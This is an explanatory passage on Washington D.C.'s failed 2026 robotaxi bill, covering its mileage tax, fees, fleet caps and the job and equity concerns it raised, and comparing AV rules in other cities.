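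It is harder to judge whether the tax treated AVs unfairly than the petrol-tax comparison suggests. *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, contrasts $6 million in fees for a first three-year AV permit with $5,500 in application fees for a human-driven ride-hailing service. But it also notes that the District taxes ride-hailing revenue at 6%, and that the bill left unclear whether AVs would pay both taxes. The revenue tax on a $15 fare is 90 cents. The 15-cent mileage tax on an average Californian Waymo trip, including its empty miles, would be about 94 cents. If the mileage tax had replaced the revenue tax for AVs, AV rides and human-driven rides would have been taxed roughly the same amount.

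Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* that a revised bill in November halved the tax to 7.5 cents a mile and cut the application fee from $1 million to $15,000. The bill kept the limit of 200 cars per company, added a citywide limit of 800 and gave half of the revenue, after costs, to public transport. Abdelhalim's estimate for Waymo's Californian cars in 2025 is about 47,000 miles a year each. At that mileage, 800 cars would raise about $2.8 million a year in mileage tax.

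Companies would also have had to move cars between wards to avoid unequal waiting times. This would have helped poorer neighbourhoods but could have increased empty driving, which the tax was meant to discourage. A small fleet makes this conflict worse. The Institute for Progress estimated that the 200-car limit would mean average waits of more than 30 minutes, and probably longer ones in Wards 7 and 8, the city's lowest-income wards.

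Bash (2026) reports in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* that the council's transport committee rejected the bill on 12 November. According to Collins (2026), in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*, the debate was largely about jobs and public safety. Fischer and Reinstein put the number of gig workers in the District at about 35,000. The ride-hailing drivers among them could lose their income to robotaxis, which would be a much greater harm than adding a few seconds to a commute.

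Rules elsewhere vary widely. In Minneapolis, the mayor vetoed an ordinance that would have required a person in every AV, and the city council failed to override the veto in October, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026). In New York, Open Plans recommends that officials consider fees on robotaxis and limits on their travel in dense commercial areas with good public transport. As of July, Congress had not passed a law to settle who regulates which aspects of AVs, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). A city that wants to charge for empty driving may lack the power to do so. NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming They're Here* (2026), a guide from an association of city transport officials, warns that state or provincial law bars many cities from regulating robotaxis at all.
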